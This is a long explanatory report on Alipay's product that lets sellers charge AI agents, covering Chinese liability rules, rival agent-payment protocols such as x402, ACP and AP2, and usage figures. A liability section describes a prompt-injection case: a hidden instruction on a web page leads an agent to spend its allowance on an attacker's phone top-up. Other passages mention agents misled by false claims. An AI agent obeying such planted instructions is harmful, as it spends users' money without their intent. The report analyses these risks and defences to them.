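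孙 explains that physical AI products, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability, while generative AI is treated differently because it mainly produces information. A buying agent falls between the two because some of the text it produces triggers payments.

OpenClaw raises a further difficulty because its makers give it away. The opinions allow courts to clear people of liability if they provide free open-source code and disclose its functions and security risks, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026) in the court's newspaper. But this relief appears in the section on intellectual property, so it may not protect a developer whose agent bought the wrong thing. A company that sells a hosted version of such an agent would have less reason to expect protection.

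### An outsider manipulates the agent

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, and an agent follows it and spends its 100-yuan allowance topping up the attacker's phone. The attacker owes the user the money, but the user may never find out who the attacker is. The phone company has delivered the credit in good faith and would normally keep the payment. The loss would then usually fall on one or more of the user, Alipay and the agent's maker.

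Whether Alipay must pay depends largely on what counts as "unauthorised" in Article 57, which does not define the word. Alipay could argue that the user allowed this agent to make any payment up to 100 yuan, so the top-up was authorised. The user could reply that permission to shop does not cover following a stranger's instructions. The convention supports the user, because it defines agents' payments as ones made with the user's authorisation and according to the user's true intention (吴秋余, 2026, *如何给AI支付立规矩？*). The user's case would be stronger still if the permission named sellers or purposes as well as an amount. Liability would be easier to decide if a thief took over the wallet connection and sent instructions directly, since that closely resembles the use of a stolen password.

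If the payment was unauthorised, Alipay would have to prove that the user was at fault, for example because they gave the wallet's authorisation code to someone else. Installing a skill from an unknown source might also count as fault, especially after a clear warning. Reading a web page with a hidden instruction should not, because ordinary users have no practical way to spot one.

Older central bank rules, from 2015, go further in the user's favour. The Payment and Clearing Association's *《非银行支付机构网络支付业务管理办法》条款释义* explains that payment companies must compensate customers first and in full for losses they cannot show the customers caused. When a company verifies payments from an account balance with fewer than two kinds of security check, the rules limit those payments to 1,000 yuan a day and require the company to promise to bear all the risk losses. The central bank may have revised these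 rules since. If they still apply, and if Machine Pay charges count as payments without full verification, Alipay would carry much of the risk of small automatic payments. Alipay could argue that it verified the user when the user set the allowance.

Article 57 requires users to report a suspicious payment at once. If Alipay then fails to act promptly, it is liable for the further losses. The convention requires members to offer an easy way to turn off agents' payments.

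The maker's liability again depends on fault. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, and in experiments by Louck and colleagues, a list of approved payees stopped every attempt to redirect a payment. A court that asks what the maker could technically have prevented might fault it for letting its agent spend money without offering such a list. But a list would not have stopped a top-up through an approved phone company.

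### The seller delivers nothing usable

The law is clearest when a seller takes the money and sends an empty reply. Under Article 51, something sold online is delivered when it enters the system the buyer has designated and can be retrieved and identified there. An empty reply or an unreadable file does not meet this test. A report that breaks off halfway may have arrived, but it is still not what the user bought, and the Civil Code lets the buyer demand a proper copy, a lower price or, in serious cases, a refund. The exception for digital goods removes only the buyer's right to change their mind, so the buyer is still entitled to receive what they paid for.

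If a seller defrauds a consumer, the Consumer Protection Law adds damages of three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. A developer who knowingly sells an empty file as a two-fen report to a hundred consumers could therefore owe 50,000 yuan on sales of 2 yuan. A crashed server is not fraud, and neither is a poor report that the seller described honestly.

The user may find it hard to prove what arrived. The fulfilment receipt that the agent sends to Alipay contains no copy of the goods. Article 53 entitles users to free payment records for the last three years, but these will probably show only that they paid, not what they received. Article 62 requires the seller to produce the contract and transaction records in a dispute, and makes it liable if a court cannot establish the facts because the seller lost or withheld those records. It would still help the user to save the seller's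 reply, because the agent may not keep it.

Alipay doesn't promise that the report will be any good, so its main duty is to know who the seller is. The State Council's *非银行支付机构监督管理条例* (2023), in force since May 2024, regulates payment companies other than banks. Its term "user" covers both payers and payees, so the requirement to identify users and verify their identities applies to sellers too. An individual developer may have no business licence, but Alipay should still know the developer's name. If Alipay skipped the required checks, Article 54 could make it liable for the resulting harm, though the user would have to show that skipping them caused the loss.

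Alipay has more duties if it acts as a shopping platform. Article 61 requires a platform to help consumers in disputes with its sellers, and the Consumer Protection Law lets consumers claim compensation from a platform that cannot provide a seller's real name, address and contact details. Processing a payment for an independent server would not normally make Alipay a platform. Its service marketplace might make it one if users or their agents buy there rather than just find a link to the seller.

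The agent's maker will rarely have to pay for a bad delivery. It might share the blame if the user lost a refund because the agent confirmed an obviously broken report to Alipay.

### The user approves a payment after being misled

Once the user has confirmed a payment in the app, Alipay has good evidence that the user authorised it, and Article 57 is of little help to the user. If the app displayed the wrong price, Alipay would have to compensate the user under Article 55 unless it proved that it had not caused the error. If the display was accurate, the user's claim is against whoever misled them.

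A seller that advertises this year's report and delivers an old one has deceived the user directly. The user can ask to have the contract cancelled and, as a consumer, can also ask for the additional damages. A seller might instead lie only to the agent, for example by claiming that a cheaper product is out of stock. The user never sees that claim but relies on the agent's recommendation, which the claim has distorted. If courts treat the agent as the user's representative, deceiving the agent should count as deceiving the user.

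Buyers will find it harder to recover money from a seller that did not lie. If a rival website planted the false claim, the Civil Code allows the buyer to cancel only if the seller knew or should have known of the deception. If the agent invented the claim, the buyer has to argue that there was a serious misunderstanding or that the agent's maker was at fault. Courts have differed on whether providers are liable for false statements by AI. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, mentions one case in which the provider was not liable for an AI "hallucination" and another in which the provider was liable for an invented criminal charge. Neither case appears to have involved a payment.

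Alipay also makes an agent of its own, the assistant Abao. If Abao misleads a user into buying something, Alipay can't argue that another company's agent made the mistake. It might still avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

Better records would help in these disputes. According to 张, the convention calls for members to develop tamper-proof evidence of the user's authorisation, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk checks. Alipay can collect such evidence more easily for Abao than for an OpenClaw-type agent on the user's own computer.

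### Recovering a small loss

Most of these rights cost more to enforce than a two-fen purchase is worth. Users can complain to the seller, ask a consumer organisation to mediate, or go to court, but an automatic refund would be more useful for small sums.

The account-protection coverage that Alipay advertised in April for OpenClaw-type agents could cover the loss. Such coverage usually pays for money stolen from an account, so it would depend on whether a manipulated agent's spending counts as theft under the terms. Payment companies' user agreements also commonly treat any instruction given with the customer's credentials as the customer's own. Under the Civil Code, however, a standard term is invalid if it unreasonably frees the company that wrote it from liability, and an agreement cannot simply remove Alipay's duties under Article 57.

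The convention may lead to better refund procedures for automatic payments. As 杜 reported, members must notify the association before they offer payments that agents start by themselves. They must also test the service and provide human support, emergency procedures and a way to roll back. Machine Pay appears to be such a service. A rollback could refund fifty mistaken searches at once, without fifty separate complaints, but someone would still have to decide whether Alipay or the sellers should pay.

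## How does it differ from other ways for agents to pay?

Alipay can reverse a mistaken payment because the buyer and the seller both have accounts with it. In most other payment systems for agents, several companies share the job of acting as intermediary, and x402, Coinbase's protocol, largely operates without an intermediary.

x402 is also the closest to Alipay's system in design, because it uses the same HTTP status code. The agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for ordinary money. The payment takes place on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, and Google's AP2 are mainly for shops. Visa and Mastercard are adapting their card networks, and WeChat Pay, Alipay's main rival in China, gives the agent a card of its own. Ant International's Agentic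 Mobile Protocol (AMP) is for digital wallets outside mainland China.

| System | Money | Who vouches for the agent | Who approves the payment | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay's receiving product | Yuan in Alipay accounts | Alipay, which knows the user better than the agent | The user, each time or through a limit set earlier | From the seller, or from Alipay in some cases |
| x402 | Almost always a dollar stablecoin | Nobody, by default | The software that controls the agent's wallet | A new transfer from the seller |
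| ACP | Whatever the shop's payment company accepts, mainly cards | Probably the company behind the AI assistant | The user, in the conversation | The shop's and the card's usual rules |
| AP2 | Cards or stablecoins | The user's signed permission or the agent's provider | The user, for one basket or within set terms | The rules of the payment method |
| Visa and Mastercard | Card payments | The card network | The cardholder, then the bank | Card refunds and disputes |
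| WeChat Pay's AI card | Yuan from a separate card | Tencent, which also makes the agent | The agent starts the payment after the user's request | Probably the merchant's usual rules |
| AMP | Money in digital wallets | Ant International's agent checks | The user, who can change or withdraw permission | A guarantee for hijacked accounts |

### A two-fen report through x402

If the seller of the two-fen industry report charged through x402, the price would be about 0.003 USDC, since two fen is about 0.3 US cents. USDC is a stablecoin worth one dollar, issued by the American company Circle.

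The agent requests the report and receives a 402 reply, with the bill in base64 in a header called "PAYMENT-REQUIRED". So far, the purchase looks almost the same as one through Alipay. Version 2 of the x402 specification lists everything in the bill, while Alipay's skill doesn't do this for Alipay's bill. The x402 bill offers one or more ways to pay, each with an amount, a token, a blockchain, the seller's receiving address and a time limit. The seller doesn't have to sign the bill. The agent's software decodes it and picks an option.

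With Alipay, the user would now open the order in the app. With x402, the agent's wallet signs a transfer that includes the payer, the recipient, the amount, a validity period (65 seconds in the specification's example) and a random number. The token's program on the blockchain rejects any number the payer has already used, so the signed transfer can't be reused.

The agent then repeats its request with the signed transfer attached. The seller usually passes the transfer to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on its behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance, the amount and the time limit, compares the transfer with the bill, and does a trial run. It then submits the transfer to the blockchain, which moves 0.003 USDC from the agent's address to the seller's. The seller then sends the report. According to Cloudflare, which helped develop x402, the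 facilitator is optional and never holds the money.

The parties to an x402 payment don't need to know who the others are. OKX, a cryptocurrency company that runs a facilitator, says x402 requires no registration or identity check. OKX instead screens payments for money linked to sanctions, theft or other crime. Alipay, by contrast, knows who the buyer and the seller are.

Alipay and x402 also differ in who risks losing money. With Alipay, the user always pays before the seller delivers. An x402 seller can wait until the blockchain has confirmed the payment, or deliver as soon as the facilitator has checked it. OKX recommends the faster option for frequent sales under one dollar, and says the seller bears the loss in the rare case that the payment then fails.

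The facilitator is another possible weak point. Coinbase's *FAQ* points out that a dishonest facilitator cannot redirect the money, because changing the amount or the recipient makes the signature invalid. But *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* notes that the buyer cannot check that the facilitator is working correctly. A faulty one could tell the seller that a successful payment had failed.

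### Limits, fees and refunds

The x402 specification leaves spending limits to the wallet software. An agent stuck in a loop could keep buying until it reached the software's limit or emptied the wallet. A user can limit the damage by keeping little money in the wallet. An agent buying one search a second at two fen each would spend 35 yuan's worth of USDC in about 29 minutes.

A small balance also limits how much money a user can lose to a prompt injection. In an ordinary 402 purchase through Alipay, a manipulated agent still needs its user to pay in the app. An agent with an x402 wallet can pay immediately, and the user may find out only after the money is gone. Alipay's standing allowance carries a similar risk.

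x402 payments can be extremely small, since USDC is divisible into millionths of a dollar. The fees are harder to shrink. Coinbase's facilitator handles 1,000 transactions a month for free and then charges 0.1 US cents for each, apart from the blockchain's own fee. For a seller with 10,000 sales a month, that comes to 9 dollars, or about 63 yuan, whatever the price of the goods. The seller of two-fen reports would lose almost a third of its 200 yuan in income. A developer selling skills at 0.50 yuan would lose just over 1% of 5,000 yuan.

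x402 is much cheaper than a card for such small sales, but not necessarily cheaper than Alipay, which charges individual developers nothing until the end of 2026. Sellers can also switch to a cheaper facilitator or run their own. Two other Coinbase payment methods could help. One settles many payments together, and the other lets the buyer authorise a maximum and pay only for actual use, much like Machine Pay's meter.

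Coinbase describes x402 payments as irreversible, so a refund requires a new transfer from the seller. A user who received an empty reply would have to persuade the seller to send 0.003 USDC back, possibly without knowing who the seller was. An optional extension in the official x402 documentation has the seller sign its offer and later a receipt, which the buyer can use as evidence in a dispute. Alipay's fulfilment receipt is weaker evidence because it comes from the buyer's own agent.

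Alipay has the advantage of being able to identify the seller and having some control over the money. But a user who wants a two-fen refund would start by asking the seller with Alipay too. Alipay's planned wallet agent would protect users much more, because it would pay only after confirming the result.

Starting to sell through x402 is far easier than through Alipay's product. Coinbase provides packages for several programming languages, and apart from those a seller needs little more than a web server and an address to receive the money. Sellers don't need a merchant contract or an industry category.

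In mainland China, however, the central bank and nine other authorities declared in 2021 that businesses dealing in cryptocurrency were illegal and that cryptocurrencies, including the stablecoin Tether, must not circulate as money. A developer in Shanghai who wants to charge local users' agents therefore can't simply choose x402 for its lower barriers.

x402 could in theory handle yuan too. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025), in *Introducing x402 V2*, explained that facilitators for bank transfers and cards would fit into the new version. The specification also accepts the code of an ordinary currency in place of a token. Someone would still have to build a yuan facilitator and get the licence to run it. A seller could perhaps serve both kinds of agent more simply, by sending the Alipay bill and the x402 bill in separate headers of the same 402 reply.

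### How much of x402's traffic comes from agents?

Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 and has since given it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports that the x402 Foundation began operating under it on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. The members do not include Tencent, OpenAI or any Ant company.

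Since x402 payments appear on public blockchains, outsiders can count them. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains by September. In *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, Ishtiaque (2026) reported that the analytics company Chainalysis had counted about 138.5 million payments on Coinbase's own blockchain, Base, by the end of that month.

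Most of this money probably didn't come from AI agents. Hodge removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He attributed 7.5% of that to agents under a generous test and 0.6% under a strict one, or about $1.9 million and $150,000 over more than a year. Both tests assume that an agent pays varying amounts, and the strict one also requires it to use several sellers or appear in a public register of agents. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would miss an agent that keeps buying the same search at the same price.

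Many of the payments are comparable in size to Alipay's two-fen example. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) cites Chainalysis's finding that 87% of the payments on Base were between 0.01 and 10 US cents. The use of AI models was the largest category, followed by data and search.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts 15.0 million dollars in x402 payments across 109.6 million transactions by April 2026, after removing tests and fake trades. That is an average of about 14 cents per payment, although the paper puts the average at a fraction of a cent. A small number of larger payments probably raises the average well above the typical payment.

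In March 2026, Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched a competitor, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). The server sends a challenge, the agent answers with a payment credential, and the server returns a receipt. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* notes that this exchange works with any payment method. Visa, which contributed to MPP, says the protocol already handles both stablecoins and ordinary money. That makes it closer to Alipay's system than x402 is in practice, but it is much smaller, with about $25,000 in payments in its first few weeks. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the protocol has no refund procedure of its own, so for an ordinary charge the seller must return the money directly.

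### ACP and AP2

ACP and AP2 are better suited to buying a bag of coffee beans than a search result.

With ACP, which OpenAI and Stripe published in 2025, a user can buy something without leaving a conversation with an AI assistant. The shop's system keeps the official basket and price. The assistant shows them to the user and passes the shop a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* lists the limits as the amount, the currency, the merchant, the checkout session and an expiry time. A thief who copied the token for a 68-yuan bag of beans could not use it at another shop or for a larger order.

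The seller has to connect its checkout system to the assistant and accept the token, but keeps its existing payment company. This makes ACP fairly convenient for established online shops, which already have products, delivery prices and a returns policy. A hobbyist selling one web search at a time would have to build a checkout system that the product hardly needs. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so ACP competes with Alipay mainly for attention abroad.

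AP2 focuses more on proving what the user authorised than on the checkout. It uses digitally signed documents called mandates. As *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) describes, the user first approves an open mandate on a trusted screen. For example, it could allow one bag of decaffeinated beans for up to 70 yuan. Once the agent has found the beans, a checkout mandate fixes the contents of the basket, and the agent signs a closed mandate for that payment.

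Another company then checks the payment mandate and issues a credential that works only for the approved purpose. The shop and the payment company each return a receipt. Aviv points out that AP2 doesn't change how card networks and banks process payments. Google's sample software can also pay through x402. The user still needs a card or x402 to move the money, so AP2 is not really an alternative to either.

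Alipay's nearest equivalents to AP2 are the ACT protocol, for stating what an agent may do, and APASS, for checking it. With AP2, the shop, the payment company and a court could all examine the same signed permission. But the experiments on AP2 showed that none of them could tell from the signature whether someone had manipulated the agent.

### Visa and Mastercard

An agent that pays by card can buy from millions of existing shops, and the cardholder keeps the right to dispute a payment. The card companies mainly have to show shops and banks that the agent is genuine and has permission.

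Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check an agent's identity. An approved agent signs its requests, and the shop checks the signature with a public key from Visa's directory. This helps the shop distinguish a customer's agent from a program that is copying its prices or testing stolen cards. Visa Intelligent Commerce, a separate set of services, gives the agent a token, which is a restricted substitute for the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses similar tokens, each tied to a particular agent.

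By mid-2026 Visa's agent payments had moved past slide demonstrations but were not yet in everyday use. Visa (2026) announced that an agent had completed a card payment in a Hong Kong test with Bank of China (Hong Kong), with the cardholder's consent and the bank's approval. On 10 June Visa (2026) also announced a partnership with OpenAI to support card payments across its products. Visa favours letting agents pay without a person approving each purchase, according to Fortune's *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026).

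Card payments carry a fixed fee, which the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) puts at about 30 US cents. The fee rules out cards for a two-fen report but matters much less in ordinary shopping, since it would be only about 3% of the price of the bag of beans.

Visa concludes that cards suit ordinary shopping and stablecoins suit payments between machines. Visa has an interest in both markets, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion. Mastercard has a separate service, Agent Pay for Machines, which it mentioned when the x402 Foundation opened.

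The right to dispute a card payment may also help less than it seems. Visa admits that the deadlines and rules of evidence for disputes assume that a person placed one clear order. If an agent bought 3,000 items in an hour and 40 were wrong, the cardholder would have trouble describing the complaint. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse such payments.

### WeChat Pay's AI card

Tencent announced on 17 June 2026 that WorkBuddy, its AI agent for desktop computers, could pay through WeChat Pay. When a user asks for a nearby dining deal, WorkBuddy suggests one from the delivery and discount company Meituan. It then starts a payment from a dedicated AI card, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 18)* (2026).

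The card is separate from the user's main WeChat Pay account. If it holds its own money, a mistaken or manipulated agent can lose only what is on the card. JD, a Chinese online retailer, proposed a similar separation on 11 June. China Daily reported that agents under JD's protocol pay from subaccounts with spending caps, expiry dates and approved payees. The protocol also checks which version of the agent the user authorised. That check would be useful in Alipay's wallet connection, where an agent can give itself any name.

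WeChat's card was still at an early stage in the summer. AI Base's *WeChat Pay Officially Launches AI Dedicated Card* described it as launched in the Mac version of WorkBuddy, but in August both 陈 and European Central Station's *The Agent Wallet That Tencent Is Currently Testing Has Been Preempted* (2026) still called it a test. European Central Station compared it with Amazon's agent payment service, which became generally available on 19 August and lets agents buy data, digital content and the use of AI models within a budget.

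Tencent's card competes more with Alipay's AI Wallet than with Alipay's product for receiving payments. It gives the user's agent a way to pay, and the first purchases were discounts from one large company. A developer couldn't use it to charge a stranger's agent two fen for a report. Tencent could build a service for that, since small shops across China already take WeChat Pay, but its June announcement was about buyers.

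UnionPay, China's bank card network, is also developing a system for agent payments. It released a framework called the Agentic Payment Open Protocol in April and tested it with a taxi booking in Hong Kong, according to UnionPay (2026).

### Ant International's protocol for wallets abroad

On 28 April 2026, the day Alipay launched the receiving product, Ant International introduced AMP, which connects agents to the digital wallets on people's phones. The company argued that existing protocols for agents mostly assume payment by card, while billions of people pay with such wallets. It says linking a wallet takes half as many steps as linking a card.

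AMP is intended for customers of Alipay+, Ant International's network of more than 40 wallets with 1.8 billion accounts. In April the company was still working with these wallets to put it into use, so the number of accounts shows AMP's possible reach, not its adoption. According to 李, the package that Alipay and Ant International were offering AI developers in September relied on both ACT and AMP.

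AMP also lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001. The smallest possible price in the receiving product, one fen, is about 1,400 times as much. No ordinary bank account can hold an amount that small, so the wallets would presumably keep a running total and settle it later. A seller could then charge for a single line of data and would not need to sell cheap requests in bundles.

Ant International advertises a money-back guarantee on every payment that an agent starts, but the guarantee covers account takeovers. The company describes it as a mechanism for its payment partners. It would probably not cover a purchase in which an agent had its user's permission but bought the wrong report.

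AMP is open source, so developers can inspect it and use it in their own software. But the Agent Trust Rating, which determines how much freedom an agent gets, is Ant International's own, so a wallet that adopts AMP could still depend on Ant International's rating of an agent.

### Recognising another company's agents

In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began working to connect their Know Your Agent systems. If they succeed, a shop in Singapore that relies on Visa's checks could also recognise an agent verified through Alipay+.

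The three companies could agree fairly easily on a format for an agent's name, its owner and its public key, but agreeing on what "verified" means will be harder. One company might check only who made the agent, while another might also test how it behaves. The companies would also need to warn each other quickly. If Ant International blocked a hijacked agent at noon and Visa learned of it at midnight, the agent could keep spending for twelve hours at shops that trusted the old approval. The companies would have to decide who pays for a loss when one of them relied on another's mistaken check.

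The work concerns Alipay+, which serves wallets outside mainland China, so it doesn't automatically cover the agents that APASS has registered for Alipay on the mainland. Recognition also wouldn't give an agent a way to pay. A shop that takes only cards might accept that an agent is genuine but still be unable to take money from its user's wallet.

### An open protocol or a single operator?

One argument for an open protocol is that it gives sellers more bargaining power. When it announced the x402 Foundation in April, the Linux Foundation (2026) promised that the protocol would stay independent of any one company. A seller who dislikes Coinbase's fee can switch to another facilitator and keep the same customers and prices, but one who leaves Alipay over the fee it sets after December can't take the customers' Alipay wallets along. An open protocol also lets a developer in Brazil sell a search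 to an agent in Canada without both needing accounts with the same payment company.

x402's openness has not yet produced much variety. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC, and that a single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026. Sellers are free to choose a facilitator, but almost all of them depend on Circle's token. Circle can freeze USDC at a suspicious address, which might stop a thief from spending it but does not return it to the victim.

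A single operator is most useful when something goes wrong. Hodge warns that on x402 no person reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the transfer, and that it can be unclear who is responsible for the agent. The payments are also too small to trigger most banks' checks on large sums and too numerous for checks designed around human shoppers. Alipay can see when a user's agent has bought fifty nearly identical searches, pause the next purchase and ask the user. Users and courts also know which company to pursue if a payment was unauthorised.

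Because of this control, honest sellers could lose money to false refund claims, while a seller paid through x402 can keep the money. The operator also learns a great deal about what people's agents buy, and can cut a seller off from most of its customers by closing one account. Public blockchains have a different privacy problem, because anyone can see the payments, though usually only under an address rather than a name.

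Some researchers are trying to add refunds to open systems. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) cites research that found no reversible payments in the blockchain designs already in use. It proposes escrow, in which the buyer's stablecoins stay on hold until the seller delivers. The buyer's permission applies to one offer and specifies when the hold ends.

Escrow would protect a buyer from a seller that sends nothing, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the seller sends a bad report. A person could review the evidence in a dispute over a ten-dollar bag of coffee, but for reports that sell for two fen, Alipay and the designers of open protocols both need simple automatic rules, such as refunding the buyer whenever the reply is empty.

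## How much is the product used, and what does Alipay gain?

By early December 2026, Alipay had not published how many sales go through its receiving product, how many sellers use it, or what they earn. Only Alipay can count these sales, whereas anyone can count x402 payments made on a public blockchain. Alipay does publish usage figures for Alipay AI Pay, its consumer product, but they cover everything users buy through an agent, including taxi rides and web searches.

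Most of those purchases probably don't involve the receiving product. When someone orders bubble tea by chatting with Alibaba's Qwen app, the money goes to a shop on Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's fast-delivery service, which accepted Alipay long before agents could pay. AI Pay's figures therefore show how many people are willing to pay through an agent, which every seller to agents needs to know, but not how many buy things sold through the receiving product, such as two-fen reports.

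### Three hundred million payments

| Date | What Alipay or Ant announced about AI Pay |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | First service, at Luckin |
| 5–11 February 2026 | More than 120 million payments in one week |
| 23 February 2026 | 100 million users |
| 26 May 2026 | 300 million payments since the start |
| 11 September 2026 | In five months, sevenfold growth in purchases delegated to agents and threefold growth in monthly payments per user |

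Alipay announced the weekly record in mid-February, and PYMNTS's *Alipay’s AI Payment and Health Apps Top 100 Million Users* gives the exact dates. The user count comes from Ant Group (2026), and Alipay reported the total of 300 million at its May conference.

Outside the record week, AI Pay handled about 180 million payments in the 36 weeks between the Luckin launch and 26 May, or about five million a week. The record week was about 24 times as busy. Usage was presumably lower in the autumn, when few services accepted AI Pay, than in the spring. But even if AI Pay had handled no payments before 5 February, the spring average would be only 12 million a week, a tenth of the record.

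Three hundred million payments by 100 million users works out to an average of three each over more than eight months. Alipay hasn't explained what counts as a user, so the 100 million may include people who paid once and never came back.

AI Pay is used much less than Tap!, Alipay's contactless service, which lets customers pay by touching an unlocked phone to a shop's terminal. Tap! passed 100 million payments a day in January, so it handles as many payments in three days as AI Pay did in its first eight months. In its record week, AI Pay averaged about 17 million payments a day.

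The receiving product was four weeks old when Alipay announced the 300 million payments. At the average rate, about 20 million of those payments would have come after its launch, and most of them were probably for other things. Ant's Li Jiajia listed taxi rides, food deliveries and AI shopping as the main uses, according to 陈. 李 wrote in the technology outlet DoNews that the great majority were orders placed inside a single "super app", and that the total shouldn't be read as proof that AI payment had taken off.

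### The free orders of February

That app was Qwen. On 15 January, Alibaba built Taobao Instant Commerce into it, so users could order food and drinks in the chat and pay with AI Pay. Qwen then ran a campaign of free orders worth 3 billion yuan for Chinese New Year. Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions* linked AI Pay's sudden growth to this campaign. 陈 agreed in August and added that Qwen had also handed out cash gifts.

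Dividing the campaign's 3 billion yuan by 120 million payments gives 25 yuan each, about the price of a good bubble tea. This is a rough guide, because the campaign did not spend all its money that week, but it suggests Alibaba could have paid for most of what people bought. Alipay has not said whether its count includes orders that cost the user nothing.

A giveaway can still have a lasting effect. To get the free drink, people had to set up AI Pay and see an agent place an order correctly, which makes a second order easier. WeChat Pay won many of its early users with cash gifts at Chinese New Year in 2014, and they stayed. But WeChat's users soon had many places to spend money, while people using an agent may find little to buy besides bubble tea.

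Li told reporters that the 300 million payments came mainly from users' demand, not marketing. This seems doubtful, since 40% of the payments were made in one week of heavy promotion, though it may be true of quieter weeks. Li also said that Alipay now focuses more on how many users stay and how many link their accounts than on the number of payments. Retention is a better measure of whether people want the service, but Alipay has not published its retention figures.

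Alibaba also pays to run the agent. Its unit for AI research and apps, which includes Qwen, lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion between July and September, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba attributed the larger loss to spending on AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app. The loss also covers model research and office software, and it was smaller than the previous quarter's 13.9 billion yuan. A busier agent needs more computing power, so more orders do not automatically mean more profit. As long as most AI Pay orders come through Qwen, Alipay's figures will depend on how large a loss Alibaba is willing to accept.

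### No new total since May

In August, 陈 pointed out that Alipay had not updated its totals for users or payments since 26 May. On 16 September, 财经网 still gave the total as 300 million in a report that AI Pay had won an industry award.

Payments continued after May, and at five million a week the total would have reached about 380 million by the day of that report, so the 300 million figure was almost certainly out of date. But Alipay had announced its earlier milestones quickly, so it would probably have announced 500 million if it had reached that by then.

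In September, Alipay instead gave growth rates. 李 reported from the Bund Summit that purchases delegated to agents had grown sevenfold in five months and monthly payments per user had grown threefold. (Read strictly, the Chinese phrasing would mean eight and four times the starting level, but people often use it loosely.) Alipay did not give the numbers behind either rate, so the rates don't show how much the product is used.

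The starting date makes a small base more likely, since almost any new service grows quickly when the count begins close to its launch. This count began in mid-April, five months before the announcement. That was just before Alipay opened AI Pay to OpenClaw-type agents and a month before it launched target-price orders on Taobao.

Payments per user can rise while total payments fall. Suppose 80 people pay through an agent once a month, mostly for the discounts, and 20 people pay six times. That is 200 payments, an average of two per person. If the 80 stop and Alipay counts only active users, the average triples to six, although the total has fallen to 120. Nothing suggests this happened, but the growth rate alone can't rule it out. A threefold rise would be much more impressive if Alipay divided total payments by the number of people who had ever used AI Pay.

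李 of DoNews expected the Double 11 shopping festival in November to show a clearer trend. Every large Chinese shopping platform used AI in its sales, and Alibaba had connected Qwen to Taobao. But 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一* (2026), published three days after the main sales day, gave no figure for payments by agents. People in the industry told the news agency that AI was already making online shops more efficient, but it would take longer to see whether the orders justified the cost of running the models. Alipay's new president, Wu Minzhi, made a first public appearance in the job at the end of November, but ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026) also gave no usage total.

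### Are sellers joining?

Without a sales total, the next best evidence would be the number of developers who have set up agent payments. One small count comes from skills.sh, which showed 60 installs of Alipay's seven skills in June. Of these, 39 were for the two seller skills and four were for the buyer's skill for 402 payments.

This is weak evidence, because the directory counts only its own installs, and Chinese users in particular may never have visited it. The numbers are also six months old. Still, they suggest that developers on that site were not eager to try the product, and that those who did were more interested in selling than buying.

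Alipay also said in May that AI Pay supported 95% of OpenClaw-type agents. That figure counts every agent the software works with, whether or not anyone has switched it on.

Of the million or more agents that APASS covered in September, only 110,000 had been active, according to 李. The smaller number is the better guide to current use, because nine out of ten registered agents had apparently done nothing beyond registering. However, Ant has not defined "active", and an active agent may not have bought anything.

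Established merchants seem keener, although what they are joining is Alipay's platform for shops and services. By 17 August, Alipay's assistant, Abao, could use more than 10,000 services, and Alipay said the waiting list for some merchants' development work stretched into 2027. The long wait could reflect high demand or a shortage of developers. On 4 November, Weimob, a Hong Kong-listed company that makes software for merchants, announced it had joined too. It can now build agents for its customers and connect the agents to the customers' existing Alipay mini-programs, the small apps that run inside Alipay, so that people can look up a shop and order by talking to Abao. Weimob could bring in many merchants at once, but it did not say how many had signed up.

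Some one-person companies make money with AI, but they can do so without selling services to other people's agents, which is what Alipay's receiving product is for. 新华网 interviewed Zhang Qianchao, who runs a custom baseball cap business with more than 80 agents on Accio, Alibaba's AI tool for international trade. The agents research trends, draw designs and answer enquiries, and Zhang sells the caps to companies abroad. At the time of the interview, Zhang was working on more than 20 orders from brands.

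### What Alipay could earn

Fees on these sales would bring in very little. At an assumed rate of 0.6%, a billion reports sold at two fen each would earn Alipay 120,000 yuan, probably less than it costs to employ one engineer for a year. Even if all 300 million AI Pay payments had averaged 25 yuan and carried the same fee, Alipay would have collected only 45 million yuan. 网易智能's *蚂蚁集团上半年利润增17%，继续加码AI* (2026) estimates Ant's profit for the first half of 2026 at about 15.2 billion yuan, more than 300 times that amount.

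That profit was about 17% higher than a year earlier, but not because of agents' payments. Ant doesn't publish its profit, so outsiders calculate it from Alibaba's share. Alibaba's income from Ant rose in the latest quarter mainly because Ant's investments gained value, though Ant's spending on technology and new businesses offset part of the gain, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. For now, Ant is funding its AI business from the rest of the company. In the previous quarter, its profit hardly grew because of spending on AI, health care and payment services, according to 中财网's *蚂蚁集团AI重金投入致季度利润几乎零增长* (2026).

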